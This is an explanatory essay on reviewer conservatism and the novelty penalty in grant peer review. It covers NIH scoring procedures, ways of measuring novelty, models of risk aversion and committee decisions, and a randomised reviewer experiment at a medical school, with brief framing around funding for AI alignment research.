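# Reviewer Conservatism and the Novelty Penalty in Research Funding, and What They Imply for Unorthodox AI Alignment Research

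## How research proposals are judged, and what a novelty penalty is

Scientists who want money for a project usually have to submit a proposal, and the funder usually asks other scientists whether the project deserves support. This practice, called peer review of grant proposals, determines much of what academic research gets done. It allocates more than $40 billion a year in the United States, according to *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016).

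Critics of peer review have long complained that expert reviewers are conservative, rewarding safe extensions of existing work and marking down ideas that depart from it. Many practising scientists regard this as self-evident. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) wrote that earlier research offered surprisingly little evidence for it, and even less that society would benefit if funders took more risks. They then studied more than 100,000 US biomedical grants and found that riskier projects were renewed markedly less often than safer ones. The most easily measured part of the complaint is the *novelty penalty*, a lower score for a more novel proposal when other measured features are equal. The term does not imply that the lower score is a mistake.

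The complaint is especially serious in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable. Its researchers disagree about which approaches are promising, largely because nobody knows whether a method that works on current models will still work on much stronger ones. Some study the internals of existing models, others build mathematical theories of what an agent is, and each group doubts that the other's work will help.

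### One application's path through review

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, lists the steps of its review procedure in *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). When a biologist applies for a standard research grant, the application goes to a panel of scientists, and at least three of them read it closely. Each writes a critique and gives a preliminary score from 1 to 9 for the project's likely overall impact. The best score is 1, so when people say novel proposals "score lower", they mean the proposals score worse.

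The panel normally discusses only the half of its applications with the best average preliminary scores. With more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 round, NIH has kept a stricter temporary rule, announced in *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Under this rule, most panels discuss only 30 to 35 per cent of applications, although those in the middle third can still be funded without discussion.

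Panels discuss each application briefly. NIH's *Study Section Chair's Discussion Cheat Sheet* (2025) allots the first reviewer three to four minutes to describe the application and the issues that drove the score, and the second reviewer two to three minutes to add to that. Every voting member of the panel then enters a final score, including those not assigned the application. NIH averages these scores, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten. In an example from NIAID, its infectious disease institute, an average of 1.34 becomes 13. Some applications also receive a percentile, which ranks them against the others that the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements* from NINDS, the neurology institute.

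Science agencies usually average reviewers' scores, according to *Choose Your Moments*, an experiment on how biomedical researchers weigh such scores. Averaging discards information about disagreement. If 1 is the best score, an application scored 1, 1 and 7 has the same average as one scored 3, 3 and 3, even though two reviewers thought the first was outstanding and none thought the second was.

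Review scores influence NIH's funding decisions but do not settle them. Until January 2026, about half of NIH's institutes set a payline, a score or percentile beyond which they did not normally fund applications. NIH (2025) acknowledged that institutes sometimes passed over applications within the payline and, in special cases, funded applications beyond it. NIH has since dropped paylines. Staff now weigh the scores and critiques against the institute's priorities, its budget, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of its grants. They draft a funding plan, and the institute's director makes the final decision. NIH (2026) conceded that applicants may find it harder to judge their chances from scores alone, but said that many institutes already worked this way. In August 2026 the agency proposed withholding the final score from applicants, staff and directors, and telling them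 only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed".

A penalty in scores therefore may not produce an equal penalty in awards. A novel application that loses half a point may lose its grant if directors follow the ranking closely, but it may still be funded if they are willing to choose lower-ranked applications. Directors who do so may also turn down a well-scored application for reasons unrelated to the reviews. Studies of scores and studies of awards measure different things, even when both are called studies of peer review.

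### Novelty, risk, distance and heterodoxy

Novelty is the degree to which a proposal departs from existing research. It does not depend on who reads the proposal.

A research project is scientifically risky when its possible outcomes vary widely or are poorly known. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, point out that outcomes in science mostly range upwards from zero, because a failed project seldom does harm and leaves the field about where it was. Reviewers can sometimes put rough odds on the outcomes. In other cases they cannot even list them, which economists call ambiguity or radical uncertainty. Azoulay and Greenblatt add that projects can be risky in several ways. The findings may be disappointing, the team may fail to carry out the experiments, a rival may publish first, or colleagues may reject a correct result.

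Novelty and risk overlap, but either can occur without the other, even though people often treat novelty as a stand-in for risk. The Human Genome Project was novel when it began in 1990, since no one had sequenced the human genome, yet existing techniques were already good enough to guarantee eventual success, and the main doubt was how long it would take. *Funding risky research* (Franzoni, 2023) points out that many lines of research are risky precisely because they have a record of failures, which a new line cannot have.

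Intellectual distance is how little a reviewer's own work overlaps with a proposal. Unlike novelty, it varies between reviewers. For example, a routine study of thyroid disease is close to an endocrinologist's work and far from a surgeon's, but it is equally unoriginal for both. Boudreau and colleagues measured distance by comparing a proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's publications.

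A research programme is heterodox when most funders and researchers in its field at the time do not favour it. This is a fact about opinion, and it can change while the programme stays the same. James Allison's work on cancer, which Franzoni and Stephan use to show that persistence can be risky, also shows heterodoxy without novelty. Allison had spent years studying antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains the immune system, and by 1995 understood that blocking it might turn the immune response against tumours. Over the following decade cancer vaccines showed very limited effect and several related antibodies caused serious harm. Clinicians grew sceptical of the whole approach, and drug companies lost interest. Allison carried on with a small biotechnology company. The resulting drug won approval in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. By the time of the clinical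 trials the idea was unpopular and risky, but it was no longer new. (One prize-winner picked out in hindsight is no guide to how often such persistence pays.)

Proposals that are novel but not heterodox are just as easy to find. A proposal to apply a fashionable laboratory technique to a disease on which nobody has tried it may be highly novel and offend no one. An alignment agenda that is fifteen years old and that most funders now pass over is closer to Allison's position, because it is heterodox but has its own literature, and its central terms have appeared together many times. Evidence that reviewers penalise novelty is only indirectly relevant to such an agenda.

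### Measuring novelty by counting pairs

To test for a novelty penalty, researchers need a measure of novelty that does not depend on the reviewers being studied. Boudreau and colleagues hired a professional librarian to tag each proposal with terms from the 26,579-term controlled vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. Proposals received about 12 terms each on average. The researchers then checked whether each pair of terms in a proposal had already been used to tag the same paper in PubMed, a database of some 21 million biomedical articles.

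A proposal with *N* keywords has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 12 keywords has 66. If 6 of those pairs have never occurred together in an article, the proposal's share of new pairs is 6/66, or about 9 per cent. Boudreau and colleagues converted these shares into percentiles, from 1 for the least novel proposal in the competition to 100 for the most novel. Because the percentiles are relative, a proposal with only a handful of new pairs could rank as the most novel if its rivals had smaller shares.

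Counting new keyword pairs has some odd results. If one out-of-place keyword has never appeared with any of the other 11, it adds 11 new pairs, a sixth of the total, while a proposal that makes an original argument in entirely familiar terms adds none. The method also depends on good indexing, which biomedicine has and most fields lack.

*A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) describes the main alternatives. Reference-based measures use the works a paper cites. The best known, which Uzzi and colleagues devised in 2013, compares how often two journals appear in the same reference list with how often they would by chance, and counts papers with rare pairings as novel. Text-based measures use a paper's wording. One of them turns titles into vectors, which are positions in a space where similar titles lie close together, and scores each paper by how isolated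 it is from its neighbours. Mixed measures combine the two approaches, for example by measuring the distance in meaning between the titles of the works a paper cites.

These measures do not always agree with one another or with human judgement. Zhao and Zhang describe a comparison of two reference-based measures with experts' assessments of published articles. The measure by Uzzi and colleagues matched the experts' assessments, and the other did not. A later test found that the Uzzi measure overlaps with interdisciplinarity, so it may partly reflect how many fields a paper draws on. Studies that reach different conclusions about whether reviewers penalise novelty may therefore have measured different properties.

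### Three claims inside one complaint

The complaint that reviewers are conservative usually combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that novel proposals score lower, that they do not deserve the lower scores, and that another way of choosing proposals would do better.

Testing whether reviewers score novel proposals lower requires the scores of every proposal in a competition, including the rejected ones, along with a measure of novelty and a way to hold quality and topic constant. Such data are scarce. Azoulay and Greenblatt had to work with funded grants because outsiders cannot see the rest, and they report that NIH destroys individual scores to protect reviewers' confidentiality, so even its own staff have only averages. Azoulay (2023) has urged that researchers use NIH's administrative records, which cover all applications, to check findings from the funded ones.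 Experiments can partly make up for the missing data by assigning reviewers to proposals at random, as Boudreau and colleagues did at an American medical school, but experimenters cannot make a real proposal more novel without changing something else about it.

Whether novel proposals deserve their lower scores depends on the proposals and on how they would have turned out if funded. How rejected proposals would have turned out is mostly guesswork, and even the quality of completed research can be hard to establish. Boudreau and colleagues said they could not rule out that novel proposals have lower expected results.

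Whether a low mark is right also depends on what the funder wants. Suppose one project has an 80 per cent chance of a result worth 10 units and another has a 10 per cent chance of a result worth 100. The expected values are 8 and 10, so a funder who cares about total value should prefer the second. A public agency that has to show legislators steady successes has a reason to prefer the safer project, and Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that a penalty on risky work may be appropriate under such constraints.

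Comparing two funding rules means comparing the whole portfolios they produce. The cleanest test would randomly assign proposals or panels to the old rule or a new one, then compare everything each rule funded, including the ordinary projects that the new rule crowded out. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, reported that nobody had yet run a randomised trial of the golden ticket, a rule that lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal the rest of the panel would reject.

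Establishing one claim does not establish the next. Reviewers might undervalue novel proposals on average, but any rule that accepted more of them might accept so many bad ones that the funder ended up worse off. A new rule could also be worth adopting where reviewers do not penalize novelty, simply because it takes everyone less time.

### Who sets the topics and who decides

Who sets the topics and who chooses among the proposals both affect what a funder supports, and discussions of reviewer conservatism often conflate the two. A funder can set the topics by issuing a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that names the subjects it wants to fund, or it can hold an open call and let applicants choose. To choose among proposals, many funders use committee review, in which several people score each proposal and the decision is made by average, vote or discussion. The funder's staff may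 decide instead. Some funders, including several in AI alignment, use other arrangements. One is a recommender process, in which several people value proposals separately and a formula turns their valuations into grants. Another is to give a single grantor a budget to spend without anyone else's agreement. When a funder gives several individuals such budgets, the practice is called regranting.

A funder can combine any way of setting topics with any way of choosing winners. In the medical school competition, the call named a disease area and the proposals with the best average scores won. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has recently been changing both. Its biology directorate aims to issue fewer, broader calls, according to *Washington Update*, from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. NSF rules that took effect in December 2025 cut the minimum number of outside reviews from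 three to two and made panels optional, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, from COSSA, an association of social science organisations. In a memorandum to its staff, NSF also allowed programme officers to rely on internal review where they do not need outside opinions to reach a recommendation. A biologist with an unusual idea might benefit from the broader calls regardless of what happens to panels, but whether the new discretion also helps depends on the programme officer.

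For an unorthodox agenda, the topic list can matter more than the reviewers. If an RFP leaves the agenda out, proposals for it are ineligible or never get written, and the loss won't show up in any study of reviewers' scores. Its advocates may then blame a timid committee for a choice the funder made before the committee met. Replacing the committee with one bold grantor would not help if that grantor had to work from the same list.

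## Why committees might turn down novel work: the theory

A novel proposal that reaches a committee can lose marks for several reasons. Most are failings that a funder would want to correct, but one is sound judgement. These reasons affect the mean score of novel proposals and the spread (how widely reviewers of the same proposal disagree) in different ways, so records of scores can sometimes help to tell them apart. There is little direct evidence on causes. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) surveyed recent work and described many of the usual explanations as possible rather than proved.

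### Risk, unknown odds and single scores

A risk-averse reviewer marks a project down because its outcomes vary widely, even when its expected value is high. Many people also dislike bets whose odds they do not know, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. Boudreau and colleagues argue that it especially affects novel proposals, because some doubt about an untried idea remains until somebody tries it. Either attitude would lower the mean score of novel proposals. Scores would probably also vary more, since reviewers who have to guess at the odds will guess differently. If guesswork were the only cause, the high and low guesses would cancel out and leave the mean unchanged, so a lower mean points to something more than noise.

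A funder with many grants has little reason to fear the failure of any one of them. If each project has a 10 per cent chance of success and their prospects are unrelated, a funder that backs 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, and with 50 projects the chance is above 99 per cent. In a 2021 white paper, Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers point out that agencies generally review proposals one at a time and then fund them in order of rank until the money runs out. Nobody in that process is responsible for considering the portfolio as a whole.

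Even reviewers who don't mind risk may undervalue long shots, because most funders ask them for a single score. Franzoni and colleagues suggest thinking of this score as the median of the outcomes a reviewer can imagine. In the earlier example, the long shot (a 10 per cent chance of 100 units) has a higher expected value than the safe project (an 80 per cent chance of 10 units), but its median outcome is zero, while the safe project's is 10. A reviewer who reported medians would therefore score the long shot far lower.

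Stephan and Franzoni propose asking reviewers to estimate separately the value and the probability of each outcome, including useful by-products, and then combining the estimates with a formula. They suspect that reviewers otherwise dwell on whether the method will work. They recall that "No crystal, no grant" was the saying when one NIH institute evaluated proposals to determine protein structures.

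### Misreading, self-interest and blame

Experts judge work in their own field quickly and well because they have learned to recognise its patterns. Boudreau and colleagues draw on psychological research which found that this skill declines sharply outside the area where a person acquired it, sometimes so far that a crude statistical formula does better. A highly novel idea lies partly outside everyone's area, so reviewers who judge it by familiar rules may misunderstand it. If their mistakes mostly count against it, its mean score will fall. Reviewers with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes and give similar scores, whereas a mixed panel is more likely to disagree.

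Specialists may also be harsher than outsiders for a reason unrelated to novelty. If any scientist can see a proposal's merits but only a specialist can see its technical weaknesses, the reviewers whose own work is closest to the proposal will give the lowest scores. A funder that looks for better-informed reviewers to protect novel work could end up with stricter ones.

*NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) recounts a well-known case in which reviewers appear to have misread a proposal by Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah. In 1980 Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on earlier work but unanimously opposed the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. They thought the introduced DNA was extremely unlikely to find its matching sequence. NIH awarded the grant but strongly advised Capecchi to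 drop the gene-targeting project. Capecchi instead put almost all the effort into it, within four years had strong evidence that it worked, and later shared a Nobel Prize.

The reviewers in that case all had a low opinion of the idea, so a rule that let one enthusiast on the panel decide would not have helped. The project went ahead because Capecchi was free to spend the money against their advice. The reviewers' estimate of the odds may also have been reasonable given what anyone knew in 1980, since long shots sometimes succeed.

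Reviewers' own careers may raise or lower the scores they give. A reviewer may favour work close to their own because it draws attention and money to the area, or mark it down because the applicant is a rival. Some may want to protect an established theory from a challenge. If self-interest were the main reason committees turn down novel work, scores would depend more on each reviewer's relation to the proposal than on its novelty. They would vary more on a panel that included both allies and rivals of the applicant. On a panel recruited from one school of thought they might vary little, and a proposal from outside that school would get low marks from every reviewer.

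Funders, like reviewers, fear blame. Critics can point to a funded project that failed, but they can rarely identify a rejected one that would have succeeded. Franzoni and Veugelers describe growing pressure on public agencies to show results, often in time for the next political cycle, while breakthroughs usually take longer. Because everyone on the panel feels this pressure, it should lower novel proposals' scores without widening the spread much. It may also affect the final decision more than the scores that reviewers submit privately, and Franzoni and Veugelers think the novelty penalty may arise especially at the panel stage. Fear of blame does not clearly favour giving the decision to one person, because a lone grantor cannot share responsibility for a failure as committee members can.

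### When novelty deserves a lower score

Novel ideas may simply be worse on average. If so, a reviewer who finds a novel proposal and a conventional one equally persuasive should still rate the novel one lower. Suppose a reviewer with no prejudice against either kind is three times as likely to back a good proposal as a bad one, whether it is novel or conventional. If half of conventional proposals are good, 75 per cent of those the reviewer backs will be good. If only 10 per cent of novel proposals are good, that share falls to 25 per cent.

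A deserved discount lowers the mean score, as misreading does, and could widen the spread, narrow it or leave it unchanged. Scores alone therefore cannot separate the two, but later results can help, at least in principle. Novel proposals should turn out better on average than conventional ones with the same score if reviewers undervalue novelty, and about equally well if the discount is right. A funder that cares mainly about rare breakthroughs would also want to compare the best results in each group.

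### Why review before the work discourages risk

Reviewers can turn down work whose results they would later admire, even if they are unbiased and care only about learning. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) explains this with a model of two kinds of review. Ex ante review happens before the research, such as when a scientist applies for a grant, and ex post review happens once the results are in, such as when the scientist submits a paper to a journal.

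In the model, a result is valuable to the extent that it changes people's beliefs. The expected value of an experiment is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A scientist who wants to publish estimates those probabilities from their own beliefs, but values each result by how much it would change their colleagues' beliefs. A scientist who is convinced that their colleagues are wrong therefore expects to surprise them. Reviewers of a grant proposal estimate the probabilities from their own beliefs, so they do not expect to be surprised.

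The effect can be large. Gross and Bergstrom measure how badly a belief fits the truth by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave a claim and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Imagine a conclusive experiment on a claim to which every reviewer gives a 10 per cent chance. Proof that the claim is true would be worth (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 to them, and proof that it is false would be worth 0.1² = 0.01. A scientist who is 90 per cent sure of the claim expects the experiment to be worth

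0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73,

while the reviewers expect

0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

An equally conclusive experiment on a claim that everyone gives a 50 per cent chance is worth 0.25 whichever way it comes out. The reviewers would rather fund this experiment, while the scientist would rather test the unpopular claim. But if the scientist tested the unpopular claim anyway and turned out to be right, the same reviewers would value the result at 0.81 when they refereed the paper.

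Ex post review does not reward all unorthodox work. If colleagues are nearly certain of a view, they will dismiss a result that contradicts it as a fluke unless the experiment is conclusive. Scientists who want to publish therefore also avoid questions that the field considers settled, however strongly they disagree with the consensus.

A proposal's score can depend on whose learning the reviewers consider. In another of Gross and Bergstrom's examples, 70 per cent of researchers are sure that there is no life on Mars, 30 per cent are equally sure that there is, and a proposed test would settle the question. The result is worth 1 to each researcher who has to change their mind and 0 to everyone else. Reviewers who consider only their own learning will all score the proposal at 0, since each expects the test to confirm what they already believe. If they consider the whole field, the doubters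 will score it at 0.3, because they expect the other 30 per cent to change their minds, and the believers will score it at 0.7, because they expect the other 70 per cent to do so. The average score is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Reviewers can therefore give similar scores even when they disagree deeply about the science. The Mars panel would unanimously reject the test even though its members hold opposite views on the question. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that this may be one reason to convene a panel instead of having reviewers work alone, because reviewers learn through discussion where their colleagues disagree and can better recognise a study that could resolve a controversy.

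The model does not show that reviewers are wrong to prefer the evenly balanced question. If the unpopular claim does have a 10 per cent chance of being true, their low valuation is accurate and the scientist is overconfident. Gross and Bergstrom do not decide whose beliefs are correct. They also assume that the competing questions are equally important, though they note that a possible COVID-19 treatment might deserve a trial even if most experts expected it to fail.

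Applicants can partly avoid this difficulty by doing some of the work first. Azoulay and colleagues report that it is not unusual for an NIH applicant to have completed two of a proposal's three aims before applying. Reviewers of such a proposal are partly judging results, so a scientist with an unpopular idea can show them evidence for it. But a well-funded laboratory can pay for early experiments more easily than a newcomer can.

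Scientists may have reason to play safe even before their proposals are reviewed. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue that part of the problem is that outsiders cannot see how much risk a researcher took or how hard the researcher worked. A project that failed because it was risky may look much like one that failed through lack of effort. Rewarding only successful results encourages hard work but makes risky projects less attractive. If scientists respond by not submitting their boldest ideas, any study of reviewers' scores will miss the most novel proposals.

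### Hierarchies and polyarchies

How an organisation combines its reviewers' verdicts also affects what it funds, even if all the reviewers are equally able and honest. The standard treatment is *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, which circulated as a discussion paper in 1985 and was published as an article in 1986. It compares two ways of arranging decision makers who sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project has to pass one screen and then another. In a polyarchy, decision makers act independently, and a project that one rejects can go to the next.

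If each of two screens independently accepts a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*². A polyarchy accepts it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*), because the project has a second chance after a rejection. The difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the probability that the two screens disagree. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The additional projects it funds are those with mixed reviews, so the choice between the two structures depends on whether such projects are worth funding.

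Sah and Stiglitz show that if half the projects are good, and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, a polyarchy does better than a hierarchy when each screen is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. As bad projects become more common, the hierarchy does relatively better, provided the screens keep the same standards.

Independent grantors may not keep the same standards, however. If they know that others have already turned down some of the applications they receive, they have reason to be stricter, and Sah and Stiglitz find that the screens in a polyarchy are more conservative than those in a hierarchy. In a special case where both systems choose their standards in this way, the polyarchy earns more when fewer than half the projects are good, which reverses the effect of a poor pool under fixed standards. The theory therefore doesn't support a general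 claim about whether decentralised funding suits fields full of bad ideas.

Most grant committees are neither hierarchies nor polyarchies. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends the analysis to a committee of *n* members that accepts a project if at least *k* approve. A committee that requires every member's approval accepts the same projects as a hierarchy, and one that requires only a single approval accepts the same projects as a polyarchy.

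### One hundred proposals and three readers

Suppose a funder receives 100 unorthodox proposals, 10 good and 90 bad. Each reviewer independently backs a good proposal with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Reviewers can partly tell good proposals from bad ones, but they reject most of each.

A reader who decides alone will fund on average 3 good proposals and 9 bad ones. If a majority of three readers must agree, a proposal needs at least two supporters, which happens with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or 0.216 for a good proposal and 0.028 for a bad one. If any one of the three can fund a proposal, its chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, or 0.657 for a good one and 0.271 for a bad one.

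| Rule | Good proposals funded | Bad proposals funded | Good share of awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 3.0 | 9.0 | 25% |
| Majority of three | 2.2 | 2.5 | 46% |
| Any one of three | 6.6 | 24.4 | 21% |
| All three must agree | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |

The majority accepts a little over a quarter fewer good proposals than a lone reader would, and nearly three quarters fewer bad ones. This makes it a good filter, but it still lowers a good heterodox proposal's chance of acceptance from 30 to about 22 per cent.

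This happens because fewer than half of readers would back the proposal. A majority of three gives a proposal a better chance than one reader when 3*p*² − 2*p*³ > *p*, or (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*) > 0. For any *p* below 1, this holds only if *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.7 the majority raises the proposal's chance to 78 per cent, at 0.5 it makes no difference, and at 0.3 it lowers the chance to 22 per cent. Majority voting therefore strengthens whatever view most readers already hold. If the readers are typical of the field, a proposal from a programme that most of the field does not favour will usually have a *p* below one half.

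Replacing the committee with one grantor raises the number of good proposals funded from about 2.2 to 3. Adding two more independent grantors raises it to 6.6. About four fifths of the total gain therefore comes from having several grantors who can each approve a proposal on their own.

The any-one rule funds 4.4 more good proposals than the majority rule but also 21.9 more bad ones, so it is better only if a good project gains more than about five times what a bad one loses. The lone reader is never the best of the three, because whenever a good project is valuable enough for one reader to beat the majority rule, the any-one rule does better still.

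The any-one rule also costs far more in grants, with about 31 awards compared with fewer than 5. Sah and Stiglitz emphasise that the amount of reading differs too. A committee whose three members read everything needs 300 readings. Three grantors who read only what the others have rejected need about 266, and a three-stage hierarchy needs about 114, because it discards most proposals after one reading.

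### Correlated readers and a fixed number of awards

The benefit of having several grantors depends on their independence. If all three always reached the same verdict, every rule in the example would fund 3 good proposals and 9 bad ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two readers' verdicts on proposals of the same quality, the any-one rule funds about 4.8 good and 16.7 bad, while the majority rule funds about 2.6 good and 5.8 bad. Correlation thus makes the any-one rule less generous and the majority rule less selective. A funder that appoints three grantors with the same teachers and the same doubts will get much less variety than it would from three independent ones.

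When grantors choose from the proposals in turn, each also faces a worse pool than the one before. After the first has taken 12 proposals, only 7 of the remaining 88 are good, or 8 per cent. After the second has chosen, the share is about 6 per cent. If later grantors become stricter in response, as Sah and Stiglitz would expect, they will fund fewer bad projects, and probably fewer good ones too.

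Many funders also have a fixed number of awards, so the any-one rule can't gain by funding more proposals. Suppose there is money for 12. A lone reader's choices include 3 good proposals. Drawing 12 at random from all those backed by at least one of three readers yields about 2.5. Taking proposals with two or three votes before drawing on those with one does best, with about 3.4, because two votes are better evidence than one when readers are equally able, independent and limited to yes or no.

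The result can change if readers can express strong support as well as mild approval. Sah and Stiglitz note that independent decision makers with a fixed number of projects have to set a higher bar, and that the better system is then whichever is more likely to accept good projects. Suppose three grantors become more selective, and each now backs 10 per cent of good proposals and 1 per cent of bad ones. Together they fund about 2.7 good and 2.7 bad proposals, slightly better than the majority of three does for a similar number of awards. If greater selectivity merely cuts both rates in proportion, to 4 per cent and 1.3 per cent, they do much worse, funding about 1.2 good and 3.6 bad.

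Wang (2026) points out in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that an agency wanting only to fund more proposals could lower its funding line and spend the same money. The argument for a golden ticket in particular is that a lone supporter knows something about the proposal that the average score doesn't show. This could be true of novel work, since *Choose Your Moments* notes that novel ideas are less likely to win consistently high ratings. But if each reviewer's score is just the panel's average plus random error, a rule that follows the most enthusiastic reviewer chooses proposals on the basis of random error.

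Lone supporters are common enough for the question to matter. In the example, 26 of the roughly 95 proposals that the majority rule rejects have one backer. In data from four sections of a Swiss National Science Foundation call, Wang found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals, or 22 per cent, had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. The data do not include later results, so they cannot show whether the supporters were right.

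## A field experiment with randomly assigned reviewers

Most explanations of reviewer conservatism predict that novel proposals will get lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues tested this prediction in a real grant competition at a US medical school. Their study is still the most direct experimental evidence on how reviewers treat novelty in research proposals.

### The competition

The school wanted research ideas on an endocrine disease, and the university's president emailed an open call to everyone there. The competition had two phases, and the researchers studied the first. In that phase, scientists working alone submitted 150 proposals, 72 of them from within the university. The proposals set out hypotheses and approaches and averaged about six pages. The 12 proposals with the best average scores won $2,500 each, and their ideas formed the basis for a second call, which offered $1 million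 in seed grants.

The researchers invited 180 of the medical school's most published academics to judge the proposals, and 142 took part. About a third had published on the disease, another third had only co-authored with someone who had, and the rest had no link to it. The reviewers averaged 101 publications each, roughly ten times as many as the applicants.

The researchers randomly divided the proposals into ten blocks of 15 and randomly assigned each reviewer one block. This produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. Reviewers worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. They gave each proposal a single whole-number score from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research". Higher scores were better, unlike on NIH's scale.

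An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), reports that the organisers' publicity encouraged "out of the box" proposals. Any reviewers who saw this publicity and still marked novelty down did so knowing that the school wanted new ideas.

### Specialists gave lower scores

The experiment's result on intellectual distance is more reliable. Reviewers were assigned at random, so those close to a proposal's subject did not systematically receive better or worse proposals than those far from it. Any consistent difference between the two groups' scores must therefore come from the reviewers.

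Reviewers who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher on average than reviewers who had. The standard error, which measures how far chance could have shifted an estimate, was 0.12, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also ranked every pairing of reviewer and proposal by how much their keywords overlapped. Proposals scored 1.10 points higher in the pairings with the least overlap than in those with the most, or 0.86 points higher (standard error 0.33) after the researchers allowed for some reviewers being more lenient in general. Scores rose steadily across the whole range as overlap fell.

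The researchers then compared the official ranking of the 150 proposals with one that used only the score of each proposal's closest reviewer. Proposals moved up or down by an average of 31.8 places between the two rankings, though Times Higher Education reported this as a drop of about 30 places for proposals in a reviewer's own field. If specialists had taken one point off every proposal, the order would not have changed.

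Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average, so 31.8 places is a large difference. Some of it must be due to chance, since the alternative ranking relied on one person's score while the official one averaged about 14 scores. The researchers argue that specialists also noticed real differences. When the researchers removed some of the noise from the specialists' scores, the two rankings moved further apart, though only for the better proposals.

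### The penalty for novelty

Random assignment cannot isolate the effect of novelty in the same way, because a proposal's novelty does not depend on who reviews it. Highly novel proposals may also be vaguer, more ambitious or written by less experienced scientists. Random assignment ensures only that novel proposals are not systematically sent to harsher reviewers.

Boudreau and colleagues therefore used a regression to compare proposals that were alike in other measured respects. They controlled for who the reviewer was and for the author's publications and citations. They also controlled for the proposal's individual keywords, number of keywords, length, references, figures and whether it had an introduction. Author data were available only for some of the proposals from within the university, which left 689 of the 2,130 scores.

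On this comparison, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64). This gap is large, at about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6 points).

The overall decline in scores, however, came largely from the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, scores rose with novelty. Reviewers apparently wanted some novelty but reacted badly to the most novel proposals, and moderately original ones faced little penalty.

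The 2012 working paper estimated how the penalty would affect a proposal's rank. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty in that paper by the raw share of new keyword pairs, which averaged 16 per cent with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Using all 2,130 scores, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points. They then subtracted 0.24 points from each proposal's score in turn and recalculated its rank. The average proposal would have fallen 6.8 places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile points. Eight of the top ten would have fallen at least one place.

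Intellectual distance has an effect of similar size. If a proposal's reviewers were all one standard deviation closer to its subject than average, the proposal would lose about 0.25 points and drop about seven places. This could easily happen in an ordinary competition, where staff may find specialists for one proposal and only generalists for another.

The 4.5-percentile-point figure does not follow from the 2016 estimate of 2.67 points, which is based on a different measure of novelty, more controls and fewer scores. Taken at face value, the 2016 estimate implies a loss of about 0.77 points for each standard deviation of novelty, three times the 2012 figure. That would correspond to a fall of roughly 20 places. Both versions show a penalty, but its size differs widely between them.

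### How far the result depends on the controls

Boudreau and colleagues report in a footnote that, without any controls, their published estimate shrinks sharply to −0.25. With a standard error of 0.20, that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Controls in the 2016 article | Difference in score, least to most novel | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reviewer, topic, author and format | −2.67 | 0.64 |
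| The same, plus intellectual distance | −2.80 | 0.64 |
| The same as the second row, plus more detail on the author's record | −3.10 | 0.89 |

Highly novel proposals thus did almost as well as the others in the competition itself. The penalty appears only between proposals that share other features, so the novel proposals tended to have other features that reviewers liked.

One such feature was probably the number of keywords. In the working paper, proposals with more keywords were both more novel and better scored. When the keyword count was left out, the novelty estimate shrank from −2.38 to −1.53, with novelty measured from 0 (no new pairs) to 1 (all new pairs). A proposal may have many keywords because it is broad or because it is detailed. If reviewers reward breadth, and broad projects contain more unusual combinations, that reward may cancel much of the novelty penalty.

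The uncontrolled difference, which was small, is the relevant figure for a funder who wants to know whether novel proposals are losing its competition. The controlled estimate is more useful to an applicant deciding whether to replace a familiar combination of topics with an unfamiliar one while leaving the rest of the proposal unchanged. It is also the figure that matches the definition of a novelty penalty.

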